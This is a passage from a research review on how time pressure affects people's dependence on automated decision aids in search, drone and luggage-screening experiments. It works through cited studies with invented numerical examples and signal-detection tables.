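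The model does not specify the mental process behind people's choices. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, attribute Rice and Keller's result to a change of strategy, in which time pressure rushed people's processing of information and moved them towards intuitive decisions. On this account, accepting the aid's answer is a shortcut. If people instead behave like the ideal user just described, they weigh the advice as before but have less evidence of their own to weigh against it. A third, simpler possibility is that people who have not finished looking when time runs out give the aid's answer because they have to answer something.

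If people adopt a shortcut, they may apply it to good and bad aids alike, and even to images they could have judged at a glance. If they are weighing evidence, they should still overrule the aid on easy images and follow it mainly on hard ones. Depending more on a reliable aid helped, but that finding fits all three explanations.

McGuire and Bernkopf also point out that time pressure may be stressful but is not the same as stress. They tested stress separately with 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, most of them serving in the armed forces. Participants predicted the next number in a sequence, saw an "AI partner's" answer and then gave a final answer. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, although participants initially heard that both were about 90% reliable. Before the task, half of the participants went through a standard laboratory procedure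 that causes stress through social evaluation and a lack of control. The procedure raised their anxiety scores and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

The researchers measured how often people switched to the partner's answer after disagreeing with it. Across the whole sample, stress made no significant difference, and people switched more often when the partner was better. Among the men who did not know that correct answers earned money, those under high stress followed the better partner less than those under low stress, the opposite of what Rice and Keller found with time pressure. The sample was smaller than planned because of the pandemic, and this last comparison involved only about 30 men. Still, the results do not suggest that stress alone produces the extra dependence, so the shortage of time itself is the likelier cause.

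People in this experiment also took longer to reject the partner's answer than to accept it, particularly when they knew about the payment. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret the slower rejections as a sign of more deliberate thought. If overruling an aid generally takes longer than agreeing with it, a tight deadline will prevent more rejections than acceptances, and dependence on the aid will rise even among people who wanted to overrule it.

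### Deadlines as a remedy for underuse

Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might eliminate the underuse of highly reliable aids. The idea has some appeal because people often remain unconvinced by explanations that an aid is more accurate than they are, while a time limit is easy to impose and doesn't require them to change their beliefs.

In the invented example, the hurried person who accepts 80% of the 95% reliable aid's recommendations scores 89%. An unhurried person who accepted the same share would score 93%, because they would have time to look properly before answering the remaining fifth themselves. The deadline achieves the right degree of dependence by making the person worse at the task. Training, feedback on disagreements or a clear statement of the aid's record would be preferable if they produced the same dependence without reducing the person's own accuracy,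 but the underuse studies of the early 2000s give some reason to doubt that they would.

If the goal is to maximise average accuracy and people accept advice more or less at random, the best policy in the example is to let the aid decide everything, which gives 95% accuracy. But an organisation that keeps a person in charge of the final decision usually wants someone to catch the aid's errors. In the example, the unhurried person catches 119 of the aid's 200 errors, while the hurried, more dependent person catches 26. A deadline tight enough to correct underuse may therefore remove much of the benefit of having a person check the aid. The proposal makes most sense where people can quickly recognise a few obvious errors and add little by looking longer. Rice and Keller reported that hurried people outperformed their aid, which suggests that such tasks may exist.

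It also requires the organisation to know how reliable the aid is. A deadline gives people less opportunity to notice that an aid has become less reliable, for instance because it is now examining images unlike those its makers tested it on. This is a risk because, in the 2009 results, time pressure reduced joint performance when the aid was unreliable. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the reliability in advance, but an airport or a drone operator has to estimate it, and the estimate may be out of date.

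Later experiments have not consistently produced the benefit. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, for example, reports two experiments in which time pressure never improved overall performance. Rice and colleagues next tested whether people who learned to follow a good aid under a deadline would keep following it once they had time to look properly. If so, the deadline would be needed only for a while, which would make the proposal more attractive.

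## Practice, consistency and target difficulty, 2010 to 2014

In Rice and colleagues' retention experiment, 72 students at New Mexico State University searched for targets in a simulated task with a 95% reliable aid. Each student completed two sessions. One group worked under time pressure in both sessions, another in neither, a third only in the first, and a fourth only in the second.

Students who had started under time pressure did equally well in the second session whether or not the pressure continued. Those who now had more time to overrule the aid still complied with it. Rice and colleagues concluded that these students kept complying because they had found it beneficial.

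### What the four groups can separate

The most useful comparison is between the two groups with no time pressure in the second session. Both had the same aid, the same amount of time and one earlier session of practice, but only one group had been hurried in that earlier session. If that group complied more, the early deadline must have had an effect that continued after it was removed. Familiarity with the aid cannot explain the difference, because both groups had practised with it. An experiment with only the group that was hurried first could not have ruled out that explanation.

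The experiment doesn't establish why the deadline still affected students after it was removed. They may have learned that the aid was usually right, which is how Rice and colleagues interpret the result, or formed a habit of pressing whichever key it recommended. They may also have become used to a fast pace and kept to it. Another possibility is that students who spent the first session mostly accepting advice got little practice at searching, and so were worse at the task by the second session than those who had practised it properly. In that case following the aid would still have been sensible, but only because the deadline had kept them from improving.

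These possibilities would lead to different behaviour if the aid changed. People who had learned that an aid was good should stop complying once they found that a new aid was bad, while people who complied out of habit would continue for longer. Rice and colleagues used one aid with one level of reliability, so the experiment did not test this. A second session with a 60% reliable aid would have tested it, if participants could discover the aid's errors. Response times would help to identify a habit of working fast.

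It is also a little surprising that performance was equal with and without the deadline. The hypothetical person from the previous section, at 80% acceptance, would score 89% under the deadline and 93% without it. If the students relied on the aid just as much without the deadline and used the extra time well, the unhurried group should have scored higher. Perhaps they did not use the time. But 72 students in four equal groups make only 18 per group. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly one standard deviation, so an advantage of a few percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

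The result still supports using deadlines for training more than it supports making them permanent. After a temporary deadline is lifted, people might continue to depend on the aid while having more time to respond. Later experiments with timers also found that behaviour persisted after the timers were removed. Two sessions are too few to show whether the students' compliance would have lasted through a month of work or a few conspicuous errors by the aid.

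### The consistency account

In *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012), Rice and Trafimow argued that a hurried person with a good aid can do better than an unhurried one because the hurried person is more consistent. On their account, someone in a hurry adopts one simple rule, such as accepting the aid's answer, and applies it every time, whereas someone with more time follows the aid on one image and overrules it on the next without any good reason for treating the two differently.

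*Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) reports a similar result without an aid. In its two experiments, people learned from experience how likely each outcome was after each of two cues. In one comparison, time pressure made them predict the likelier outcome more often, and their performance improved. Predicting from such a cue is much like following the aid in Wiegmann's task, where people could not see the evidence and lost accuracy when they randomly departed from the likelier answer. However, the improvement appeared in only one of the comparisons, so time pressure does not reliably have this effect.

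Rice and Trafimow tested their account with potential performance theory (PPT), which they had introduced in 2008. The theory divides a person's performance into a strategy and the consistency with which the person applies it. Strategy covers everything systematic about the person's answers, including mistaken beliefs. Consistency is the correlation between the person's answers in two blocks made up of the same trials. *Using PPT to analyze suboptimal human-automation performance* (2010) had already applied the method to automation.

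*Our Students Suffer from Both Lack of Knowledge and Consistency* (Rice, Geels and colleagues, 2011) sets out the steps using school tests, and the same steps work for images. A hypothetical person must judge whether each of 100 images contains a target, and half of them do. As in Wiegmann's task, the person cannot see the evidence but has an aid that is 80% reliable. The person follows the aid on a random 90% of trials and contradicts it on the rest.

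First, the person judges all 100 images in each of two blocks, with the aid giving the same recommendation for an image both times. In each block the person is right on 74 images (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), with 37 hits, 13 misses, 13 false alarms and 37 correct rejections.

The second step turns this table into a correlation between the person's answers and the correct ones:

accuracy correlation = (hits × correct rejections − misses × false alarms) / √(product of the four totals)

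The four totals are the numbers of images with a target, images without one, "target present" answers and "target absent" answers. All four are 50 here, so the correlation is (1,369 − 169) / 2,500, or 0.48.

The person answers an image the same way both times if they follow the aid twice (81% of images) or contradict it twice (1%), so their answers are consistent for 82% of images. When the two possible answers are equally common, the correlation between the first and second answers is 2 × 0.82 − 1, or 0.64.

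The fourth step estimates what the accuracy correlation would be without the randomness, using a correction from classical test theory:

corrected correlation = accuracy correlation / √consistency

This gives 0.48 / 0.8, or 0.60. The last step converts the corrected correlation back into a table with the same four totals. The table has 25 + 25 × 0.60, or 40, hits and 40 correct rejections, so the person's "potential" accuracy is 80%, the same as the aid's reliability. The method recovers the rule this person was following and shows that inconsistency lowered their accuracy by 6 percentage points.

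Rice and colleagues had 346 students each take one of 13 true-or-false tests twice. Each test had 50 questions. The students averaged 72% correct with a consistency of 0.61, and their average potential score was 80%. Perfect consistency would have raised scores most on the test of memory for digits, from 79% to 99%, and least on the astronomy test, by 3 percentage points.

Estimates for individuals are less reliable. One student scored 68% in algebra and had a potential score of 100%. If that student answered "true" and "false" about equally often, a consistency of around 0.13 would produce this result. But with only 50 questions, the student's real consistency could plausibly have been as high as 0.4, which would lower the potential score to about 78%. In computer simulations, *Using a sharp instrument to parse apart strategy and consistency* (2011) found very little bias with 50 or 100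 trials per person when the theory's assumptions held. When the independence assumption failed, the results were biased, but only slightly unless the failure was large.

### Is consistency a cause of the gain?

If an aid gives the same recommendation each time an image appears, people who accept more of its recommendations will usually become more consistent. A rise in consistency under time pressure might therefore be a second measure of dependence on the aid rather than a separate reason for the improvement.

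One way to check is to apply potential performance theory to the invented person from the previous section, whose behaviour is already known. This person accepts 30% of the aid's answers outright when unhurried and 80% when hurried, and the deadline cuts their own accuracy from 85% to 65%. Whether they accept the aid's answer is random each time an image is shown. The model has no term for consistency. The results also depend on whether the person's own errors fall on different images each time or always on the same ones.

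| Aid and the person's own errors | Consistency, unhurried → hurried | Observed accuracy | Potential accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% reliable aid, errors on different images | 0.59 → 0.73 | 88% → 89% | 99% → 96% |
| 95% reliable aid, errors on the same images | 0.84 → 0.77 | 88% → 89% | 91% → 95% |
| 60% reliable aid, errors on different images | 0.39 → 0.66 | 77.5% → 61% | 94% → 64% |

In the first row, observed accuracy and consistency rise while potential accuracy falls. A researcher using the theory would conclude that the deadline had made the person's strategy slightly worse, but that greater consistency had more than made up for it. Rice and Trafimow's account predicts this pattern, and here it comes entirely from accepting more of the aid's answers.

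In the second row, behaviour changes in the same way and accuracy rises by the same amount, but consistency falls and potential accuracy rises, so the researcher would credit a better strategy. The rows differ only in whether the person's own errors recur on the same images. The split between strategy and consistency therefore depends on the kind of errors that the aid's answers replaced, and it doesn't show what made people more accurate.

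With the 60% reliable aid, consistency rises more than it does with the good aid, but accuracy drops by 16.5 points. Someone who accepted every answer from this aid would be perfectly consistent but right only 60% of the time. The result fits the 2009 drone experiment, in which joint performance with an unreliable aid suffered under time pressure. Consistency helps only when the rule people apply is better than what they would otherwise have done, which, with an aid, depends on the aid's reliability.

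Some evidence also suggests that measuring consistency adds little to the accuracy table. MacDonald and Trafimow (2013) derived a formula that estimates consistency from the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections in a single block, without repeating any trials. In data from a two-choice experiment, the estimates accounted for more than 90% of the variation in observed consistency. If that held for aided judgements, reporting that consistency had risen would add little to reporting that errors had fallen. It may not hold, because the first two rows of the table have the same observed accuracy but very different consistency.

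The consistency account is more convincing as a description of what unhurried people do wrong. Underuse is usually explained by people trusting the aid too little, but on Rice and Trafimow's account they may trust it enough and apply that trust inconsistently. People who underrate an aid need better information about it, while people who waver need a fixed rule, such as overruling the aid only when they can point to the target. In Wiegmann's task, wavering was the only problem. When people can see the images, some of what looks like wavering will be justified disagreement, and a rule that stops it would also stop them from catching the aid's errors.

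A rise in consistency under a deadline is also evidence that people depend more on the aid, because hurry alone should make them more erratic. If the hypothetical person with the 95% reliable aid still accepted only 30% of its answers under the deadline, and made errors on different images each time, consistency would fall from 0.59 to 0.25. A rise is therefore hard to explain unless people have started to follow some rule, and the obvious rule is to accept the aid's recommendation.

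To show that consistency itself is a cause, an experimenter would have to raise it without changing how often people follow the aid. The experimenter could, for example, train people to judge the images more uniformly on their own, or compare hurried and unhurried people who agree with the aid equally often. If the hurried group still did better, something other than how much they depended on the aid would have to explain the difference.

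### Easy and hard targets

Tunstall and Rice next varied the difficulty of the search as well as the time available. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, they suggest that following the aid under time pressure helps only when targets are hard to find, but the result they report is weaker: it was less beneficial for easy targets than for hard ones. The smaller benefit could still be worthwhile, so the finding does not establish that hurrying people is useless or harmful when targets are easy. Tunstall, Rice and colleagues (2014) presented a four-page version, *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*, to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in Chicago. It is not an independent replication because it comes from the same research group.

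A smaller benefit for easy targets would make sense if a deadline impairs people's own judgement of them less. People often find an easy target well before time runs out, whereas a deadline is more likely to cut off the search for a hard one. A hurried person looking for easy targets is therefore still nearly as accurate as a good aid and has little to gain by copying it.

The table uses the accuracy formula from the previous section to quantify this. It assumes that the aid is 95% reliable and that an unhurried person accepts 30% of its answers outright. Under the deadline, the person accepts either the same 30% or 80%. The accuracy figures for judging alone are invented, and the row for hard targets uses the same ones as before.

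| Targets | Accuracy alone, unhurried → hurried | Joint, unhurried | Joint, hurried and no more dependent | Joint, hurried and more dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% → 90% | 95% | 91.5% | 94% |
| Hard | 85% → 65% | 88% | 74% | 89% |
| Very hard | 70% → 60% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88% |

Under the deadline, relying more on the aid raises accuracy by 2.5 points for easy targets and 15 points for hard ones. The gain is small for easy targets because the hurried person is only 5 points less accurate than the aid.

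Whether a deadline is worth imposing depends on how the score with it compares with the unhurried score. The deadline lowers the score by 1 point for easy targets and raises it by 1 point for hard ones. For very hard targets it raises the score by 10.5 points, even though it reduces people's own accuracy by only half as much as it does for hard targets. This gain is so large because people without a deadline were right only 70% of the time on their own, yet still rejected much of the advice from an aid that was right 95% of the time.

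The consistency account predicts the same difference between easy and hard targets. *The harder the task the more inconsistent the performance* reports three visual search experiments that made the task harder by adding items, lowering the contrast or putting more distracting material in the background. Performance fell each time, mostly because of lower consistency, according to an analysis using potential performance theory. If people are already consistent on easy targets, a fixed rule can remove much more inconsistency on hard ones. The difficulty experiments therefore can't settle whether consistency is a cause or a by-product of following the aid.

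They also cannot show whether hurried people take a shortcut or weigh the evidence. People who weigh the evidence would gain most on hard images, but so does the person in the table, who uses a crude shortcut, accepting 80% of the aid's advice at every level of difficulty. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare how often people accept the aid's advice, especially its wrong advice, on easy and hard images.

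Those errors matter most when the target is easy to see, because a person could correct many of them with a glance. In the example, a hurried person judging alone would get 90% of the easy images right, and the same share of those on which the aid is wrong. But a hurried person who accepts 80% of the aid's answers outright would repeat 82% of its errors on easy images, compared with 33.5% for the unhurried person.

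An organisation would find it difficult to impose a deadline only where it helps, because nobody knows in advance which bags contain well-hidden knives and which contain plainly visible ones, so the same time limit has to cover both. If the easy and hard targets in the table were equally common, the point gained on hard targets would cancel the point lost on easy ones, and the average score would stay unchanged at 91.5%.

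## Drone control and strike planning with less time, 2009 to 2026

In Rice and colleagues' simulated drone missions, people only searched for targets. People in military command also match weapons to missions, choose between vehicles and decide whether to attack, often while watching other displays. Several experiments have limited the time for decisions like these, but only two recorded how people used the aid. In one, missile planners could call on the automation as often as they liked, and in the other, people accepted or rejected advice about which vehicle to send. The rest measured accuracy, workload or feelings of responsibility, which indicate little about how much people depended on the aid.

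### Calling on a planning aid

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, most of them MIT students, to match missiles on ships to planned missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Within those rules, a good plan covered the high-priority missions first, and used missiles likely to hit and ships due back in port soon. Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the automation for one. The automated plan always obeyed the rules, so the aid made no false alarms or misses. But the plan was usually not the best available, and participants knew this.

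Everyone completed two scenarios. In one, they had five minutes to produce a plan. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the mission priorities, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of making more calls to the automation were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the final plans did not differ significantly.

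To look for a change of strategy, Boussemart and colleagues also counted three recurring sequences of actions, which together made up about 85% of what participants did. They found no significant difference between the scenarios. One of the sequences was choosing a criterion, calling the automation and evaluating the result, so one might have expected it to become more common as calls increased. With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

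The doubled odds are also hard to attribute to hurry, because participants who received new orders had to make two plans instead of one. Someone who always starts by calling the automation would call it once in the calm scenario and twice in the other, however much time they had. Calls did not differ between the scenarios in the first three and a half minutes, which makes it unlikely that one was simply harder, but the second plan could still explain the extra calls. A third scenario, in which the new orders arrived with plenty of time left, was needed to separate the effect of hurry from that of the second plan.

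A planner who calls the automation is also only asking for help, and may rework the result. The best performer in the hurried scenario called the automation after the new orders arrived, then changed the assignments of two missiles. A US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights by computer accepted the automated plans as good enough. Some participants refused to use the automation because they disliked an unfamiliar algorithm that the experimenters had described as suboptimal.

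Several participants said afterwards that they should have called on the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. In target detection, by contrast, the aid's answer is already on the screen. When people have to remember an aid and decide to use it, time pressure may also stop them from using it.

### Accepting and rejecting advice about vehicles

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft asked participants to assign uninhabited vehicles to missions. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice on each mission. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload.

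*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, by the same group (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), describes the task. The aid recommends one of two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. The better vehicle depends on how soon each would arrive, how easily others would discover it and how much fuel it would burn. Each factor has a percentage weight that changes from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain alter the scores. In later versions of the task, the aid made errors by overlooking a relevant condition or miscalculating its effect. A person can catch such an error by redoing the calculation, but that takes time.

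In this research, the "signal" is correct advice, not a target. A hit means accepting correct advice, and a correct rejection means rejecting wrong advice. Sensitivity (d') measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and a negative criterion (c) means they lean towards accepting advice.

People can use an aid less accurately by accepting more of its wrong advice, rejecting more of its correct advice, or both. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that Tatasciore and Loft's participants detected fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter time limit, so they accepted more of its wrong advice. Salatino and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance.

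But with only two vehicles to choose from, wrong acceptances also increase when people simply judge less accurately, as in the hypothetical example in the discussion of the 2009 experiments. In that example, a deadline lowers a person's own accuracy from 85% to 65%, and the person either still accepts 30% of advice outright or now accepts 80%.

| Invented person | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
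|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 89.5% | 40.5% | 1.49 | −0.51 |
| Hurried, no more dependent | 75.5% | 54.5% | 0.58 | −0.40 |
| Hurried, more dependent | 93% | 87% | 0.35 | −1.30 |

Sensitivity drops sharply whether or not the person depends more on the aid. Acceptance of correct advice falls if the person only judges worse, but rises if they have become more dependent. The criterion also distinguishes the two cases, since it moves far towards acceptance only when dependence rises.

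So less accurate use of the aid and fewer detected errors are good evidence that a shorter time limit hurt performance in this task, but weak evidence that people relied on the aid more. This harm does not contradict the gains Rice and colleagues reported with a highly reliable aid. In the invented example, the deadline helped only when the aid was right more than 93% of the time, and the aids in the group's later vehicle experiments were right 75 or 80% of the time.

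### A more transparent aid

Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much the display showed about how the aid reached its recommendation. In the group's later descriptions of the task, the basic display shows how the aid weighted arrival time, discoverability and fuel. The fuller display also shows which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, which conditions it included and how it calculated each score. For example, if the aid did not account for rain, the graph has no rain symbol.

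People used the more transparent aid more accurately, trusted it more and found it more usable, but they still did worse with 12 seconds than with 25. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information. This may be because people need time to read the explanation as well as the mission.

Tatasciore and colleagues report that in the time-pressure experiment, the fuller display mainly helped people accept correct advice and did less to help them reject wrong advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of the group's experiments, including that one, and found the same pattern. Transparency raised hits and sensitivity, left correct rejections about the same, and made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

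One of the six had 73 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time. The fuller display raised the acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%, and the criterion moved from −0.30 to −0.48. Correct rejections were slightly lower, but not significantly so. Accepting four points more of the correct advice adds 3.2 points to overall accuracy, which is worth having. The display therefore helps when people underuse the aid, but it would do little for an organisation worried about hurried staff approving the aid's mistakes, even though it shows them the evidence of those mistakes.

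People may not read the extra material closely even when they have time. When participants could choose the fuller display, they did so on only 41% of missions. They had up to 24 seconds per mission in one experiment and 30 in the other, and the only drawback was the effort of reading. They chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult.

### Accuracy as the only clue

The drone-operator experiment in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Liu, Ghatas and colleagues, 2017) varied the two factors needed to test Rice's findings, the reliability of the aid and the time limit. The aid was a target recogniser that drew red boxes around the vehicles it classed as targets in aerial photographs. It was right 40% or 80% of the time, and the students using it did not know which. They had 5 or 10 seconds to correct the boxes and accept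 the result, or to reject it if there was no target. Each of the 24 students worked under all four combinations of reliability and time limit, while also dealing with intruding aircraft, proposed route changes and warning lights.

| Aid reliability | Time limit | Accuracy | Time per image | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 s | 84.9% | 2.4 s | 39 |
| 40% | 10 s | 86.0% | 2.5 s | 32 |
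| 80% | 5 s | 85.5% | 2.4 s | 37 |
| 80% | 10 s | 77.8% | 2.8 s | 36 |

Liu and colleagues report that accuracy was significantly higher with the 5-second limit (p = .016), and suggest that students became less engaged because 10 seconds was too long. However, the significance tests do not match the averages. Mean accuracy was 85.2% at 5 seconds and 81.9% at 10 seconds. With 24 people in every condition, that difference gives a sum of squares (the quantity on which the test is based) of 24 × 3.31², or about 263, for time pressure. The averages give 341 for reliability. The paper lists these two values the other way round.

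One of the paper's two tables therefore seems to have its labels swapped. If the averages are labelled correctly, reliability had a significant effect on accuracy, with students less accurate when using the more reliable aid, and the time limit did not (p = .069). The response times have the same mismatch. The paper reports that students were significantly faster with the less reliable aid but not under the shorter limit. By its averages, the significant difference should be the one between time limits, which is also more plausible.

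Swapping the labels on the averages instead would only exchange the two middle rows of the table, where accuracy is nearly the same. Either way, the 80% reliable aid with 10 seconds stands out, because students scored slightly below what the aid would have achieved alone. With 5 seconds, they scored above it. This resembles Rice and Keller's finding that only hurried people matched or beat a reliable aid. The resemblance is faint, though, because the interaction between reliability and time was not significant (p = .070). Scores with the 80% reliable aid and 10 seconds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points.

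Liu and colleagues did not count how often students accepted the recogniser's boxes, and they had no unaided condition. Still, the students' accuracy with the poor aid limits how much they could have depended on it. If the recogniser was right on 40% of images and students were right on 85% even with 5 seconds, they must have corrected at least 45 of every 60 errors, or three quarters. The same calculation is almost no use for the better aid, since a student who copied it blindly would already score 80%.

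That limit also covers late answers. When time ran out, the system accepted the recogniser's boxes as they stood, so a student who was slow counted as agreeing with the aid. Liu and colleagues suggest that late answers may have affected their results. But at most a quarter of the images can have timed out with the aid wrong, and the true share was probably far smaller, because students took about 2.4 seconds on average, roughly half of the 5 seconds allowed. The deadline was therefore loose, and workload ratings were only about 4 points out of 100 higher under it.

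In another drone experiment from the same group, *Effect of Time Pressure and Target Uncertainty on Human Operator Performance*, Liu, Peterson and colleagues crossed time pressure with target uncertainty rather than with an aid's reliability. This experiment too measured performance and workload, not dependence.

### Responsibility for simulated strikes

Salatino and colleagues used much tighter limits and studied moral decisions. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators, who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were dilemmas, in which attacking would endanger civilians or infrastructure but holding back could mean losing allied troops. In half of the blocks, an AI system gave a recommendation after participants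 had looked over the scenario and before they decided.

The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly favored attacking, 2% of those that clearly favored not attacking, and 60% of the dilemmas. The paper reports no significant influence on attack rates other than the type of scenario, so the shorter time limit and the AI seem to have made no detectable difference.

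This does not show that participants ignored the AI. Suppose someone working alone attacks in 60% of the dilemmas, and the AI also recommends an attack in 60% of them, but not the same ones. If that person started copying the AI on every trial, their attack rate would still be 60%. Detecting dependence requires comparing decisions when the AI recommended an attack with decisions when it advised against one. The paper does not make this comparison or report the AI's reliability.

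Participants also rated how responsible they felt for each decision, on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings averaged 75 without the AI and 69 with it. They averaged 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds, and the drop was clearest in the dilemmas, from 74 to 70. Salatino and colleagues link the effect of time to overreliance on automated systems. A simpler explanation is that people feel a little less responsible for any decision they had to rush. The averages for each time limit include the trials without the AI, and the paper reports no sign that the shorter limit lowered ratings more when the AI was present.

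### One time limit for everyone

In two further experiments every participant had the same time limit. Liu, Jaramillo and Vincenzi (2015), in *The Effects of System Reliability and Task Uncertainty*, gave all participants 5 seconds to check and correct an aid's target identifications. The aid's reliability and the targets' uncertainty both affected how long people took, but neither significantly affected accuracy. The experiment had no condition with a more relaxed time limit, so its results can't establish whether time pressure reduced the effect of the aid's quality. The paper's full title describes the condition as "high time pressure", but students in the 2017 experiment needed only about half of the same 5 seconds.

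The newest study of this kind concerns future fighter crews who fly alongside AI-controlled drones and have to approve or reject the targets the drones propose. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) put 40 military aircrew through a 15-minute low-altitude flight in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a request appeared in the cockpit with an image and a short statement about where the target lay relative to a reference point. Participants had 10 seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were false.

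The researchers varied training but did not vary time. After the first flight, 18 participants practised for 45 minutes on 160 such requests, with feedback after each one. The other 22 did not practise, and everyone flew again the next day.

| Group | Errors, first → second flight | Response time, first → second flight |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% → 25% | 7.5 s → 6.0 s |
| Untrained | 51% → 43% | 7.9 s → 7.1 s |

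The trained group improved significantly more on both measures. Perceived workload fell by similar amounts in both groups.

On the first flight, both groups were wrong about half the time. Participants would have that error rate if they guessed or if they approved every target the drones proposed, and only the second would be dependence on the aid. Separate error rates for true and false statements would distinguish the two, but Hurault and colleagues report only the total.

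Before training, participants used about three quarters of the 10 seconds allowed, and some requests may well have run out of time. After 45 minutes of practice, they needed 6 seconds and made half as many errors. A limit that is tight for beginners can therefore be fairly comfortable after practice, so results from students who have just learned a task may overstate how much a deadline would affect experienced operators.

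## Searching luggage and medical images with an aid, 2020 to 2024

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin studied how people find a target in an image, a simpler task than the military simulations. In three papers, one of them with Lydia Heilmann, they compared people with and without an aid under two time limits. They never found that less time improved the joint result of person and aid. The aid protected people from the harm of hurrying in only some experiments.

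### Advice before or after the inspection

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments. Some participants screened X-ray images alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had a less reliable one. They had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds for others. In one experiment, the aid's advice appeared before the inspection. In the other, participants inspected the image, saw the advice, and then made their final decision.

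When the advice came before people made their own assessment, the shorter time limit made performance worse with or without an aid, but when it came afterward, the shorter limit hurt only people working alone. Groups with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the harm done by time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment.

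The advice-first result is hard to reconcile with a large increase in dependence on the highly reliable aid. Suppose a deadline cuts a person's unaided accuracy from 85% to 75%, and the aid is right 95% of the time. In the simple model used for the 2009 experiments, someone who accepts 30% of the advice outright under both time limits drops from 88% to 81%. Someone who raises that share to 80% under the deadline improves from 88% to 91%, which should have been noticeable. But a small increase in dependence could have gone undetected, because a 7-point loss with the aid is hard to distinguish from a 10-point loss without it.

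The same result does not mean that hurried people relied on the aid less. Salatino and colleagues, summarizing this research, write that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations, but this does not show whether they did so more often with 4.5 seconds than with 9.

In the advice-second experiment, even the less reliable aid removed the loss of accuracy from hurrying. Arithmetic may explain part of this. For example, someone whose own accuracy falls from 90% to 80% under a deadline, and who accepts half the advice of an aid that is right 60% of the time, scores 75% without the deadline and 70% with it. The aid halves the loss, but this person would have done better alone with or without the deadline, so a small loss under time pressure is not enough reason to recommend an aid.

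The order may matter because someone who sees the alarm first and then finds nothing in 4.5 seconds may reject it, even though they have barely looked. Someone who sees the alarm after a rushed search already knows how little they saw, and can treat the advice as a second opinion. This explanation is a conjecture. The two orders were used in separate experiments, so differences between the samples may also have contributed.

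### Five or ten seconds per bag

Rieger and colleagues used the sliding-window task described earlier, with its 85% reliable aid. Their 45 participants were novices aged 22 to 40; 24 had 10 seconds per bag and 21 had 5 seconds. After practising on whole images, each participant screened 240 bags, half with the aid and half without, and saw a percentage score after each block of 60. The bags were cluttered, but the guns and knives were easy to recognise and had little lying over them.

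The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the paper's averages and the sizes of the two groups. All the figures combine bags screened with and without the aid.

| Time per bag | Targets caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 94.3% | 13.5% | 90.4% | 2.81 | −0.24 |
| 5 s | 84.9% | 17.5% | 83.7% | 1.96 | −0.05 |
| Aid alone | 96.7% | 26.7% | 85% | 2.59 | −0.56 |

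People were better than the aid at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones when they had 10 seconds, but worse when they had 5. With the shorter deadline, the share of weapons missed rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate rose by 4.

The aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3% of bags judged correctly without it to 86.3% with it. Participants caught about 90% of the targets either way, but false alarms rose from about 13% to 17%. Their criterion moved from −0.10 to −0.20, meaning they were more willing to answer "target present", as one would expect with an aid whose errors are mostly false alarms.

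These averages also give a rough range for overreliance. The aid raised a false alarm on 8 of every 30 harmless bags. Participants must have accepted about 29% of those false alarms if the aid's all-clears prevented none of their own, and about 65% if the all-clears prevented all of them. The true share is probably between these figures, so participants were far from copying the aid.

Time pressure did not detectably change the aid's effect on accuracy, response time, sensitivity, the criterion or how much of each bag people searched.

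Accuracy could not have revealed an increase in dependence anyway. Hurried people working alone were right about 85% of the time, the same as the aid, so copying it more would have left their score unchanged. Take an invented person who, under the deadline and without help, catches 85% of targets and raises false alarms on 15% of harmless bags:

| Aid's answers accepted outright | Targets caught | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
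|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 15% | 85% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 88.5% | 18.5% | 85% | 2.10 | −0.15 |
| 80% | 94.3% | 24.3% | 85% | 2.28 | −0.44 |

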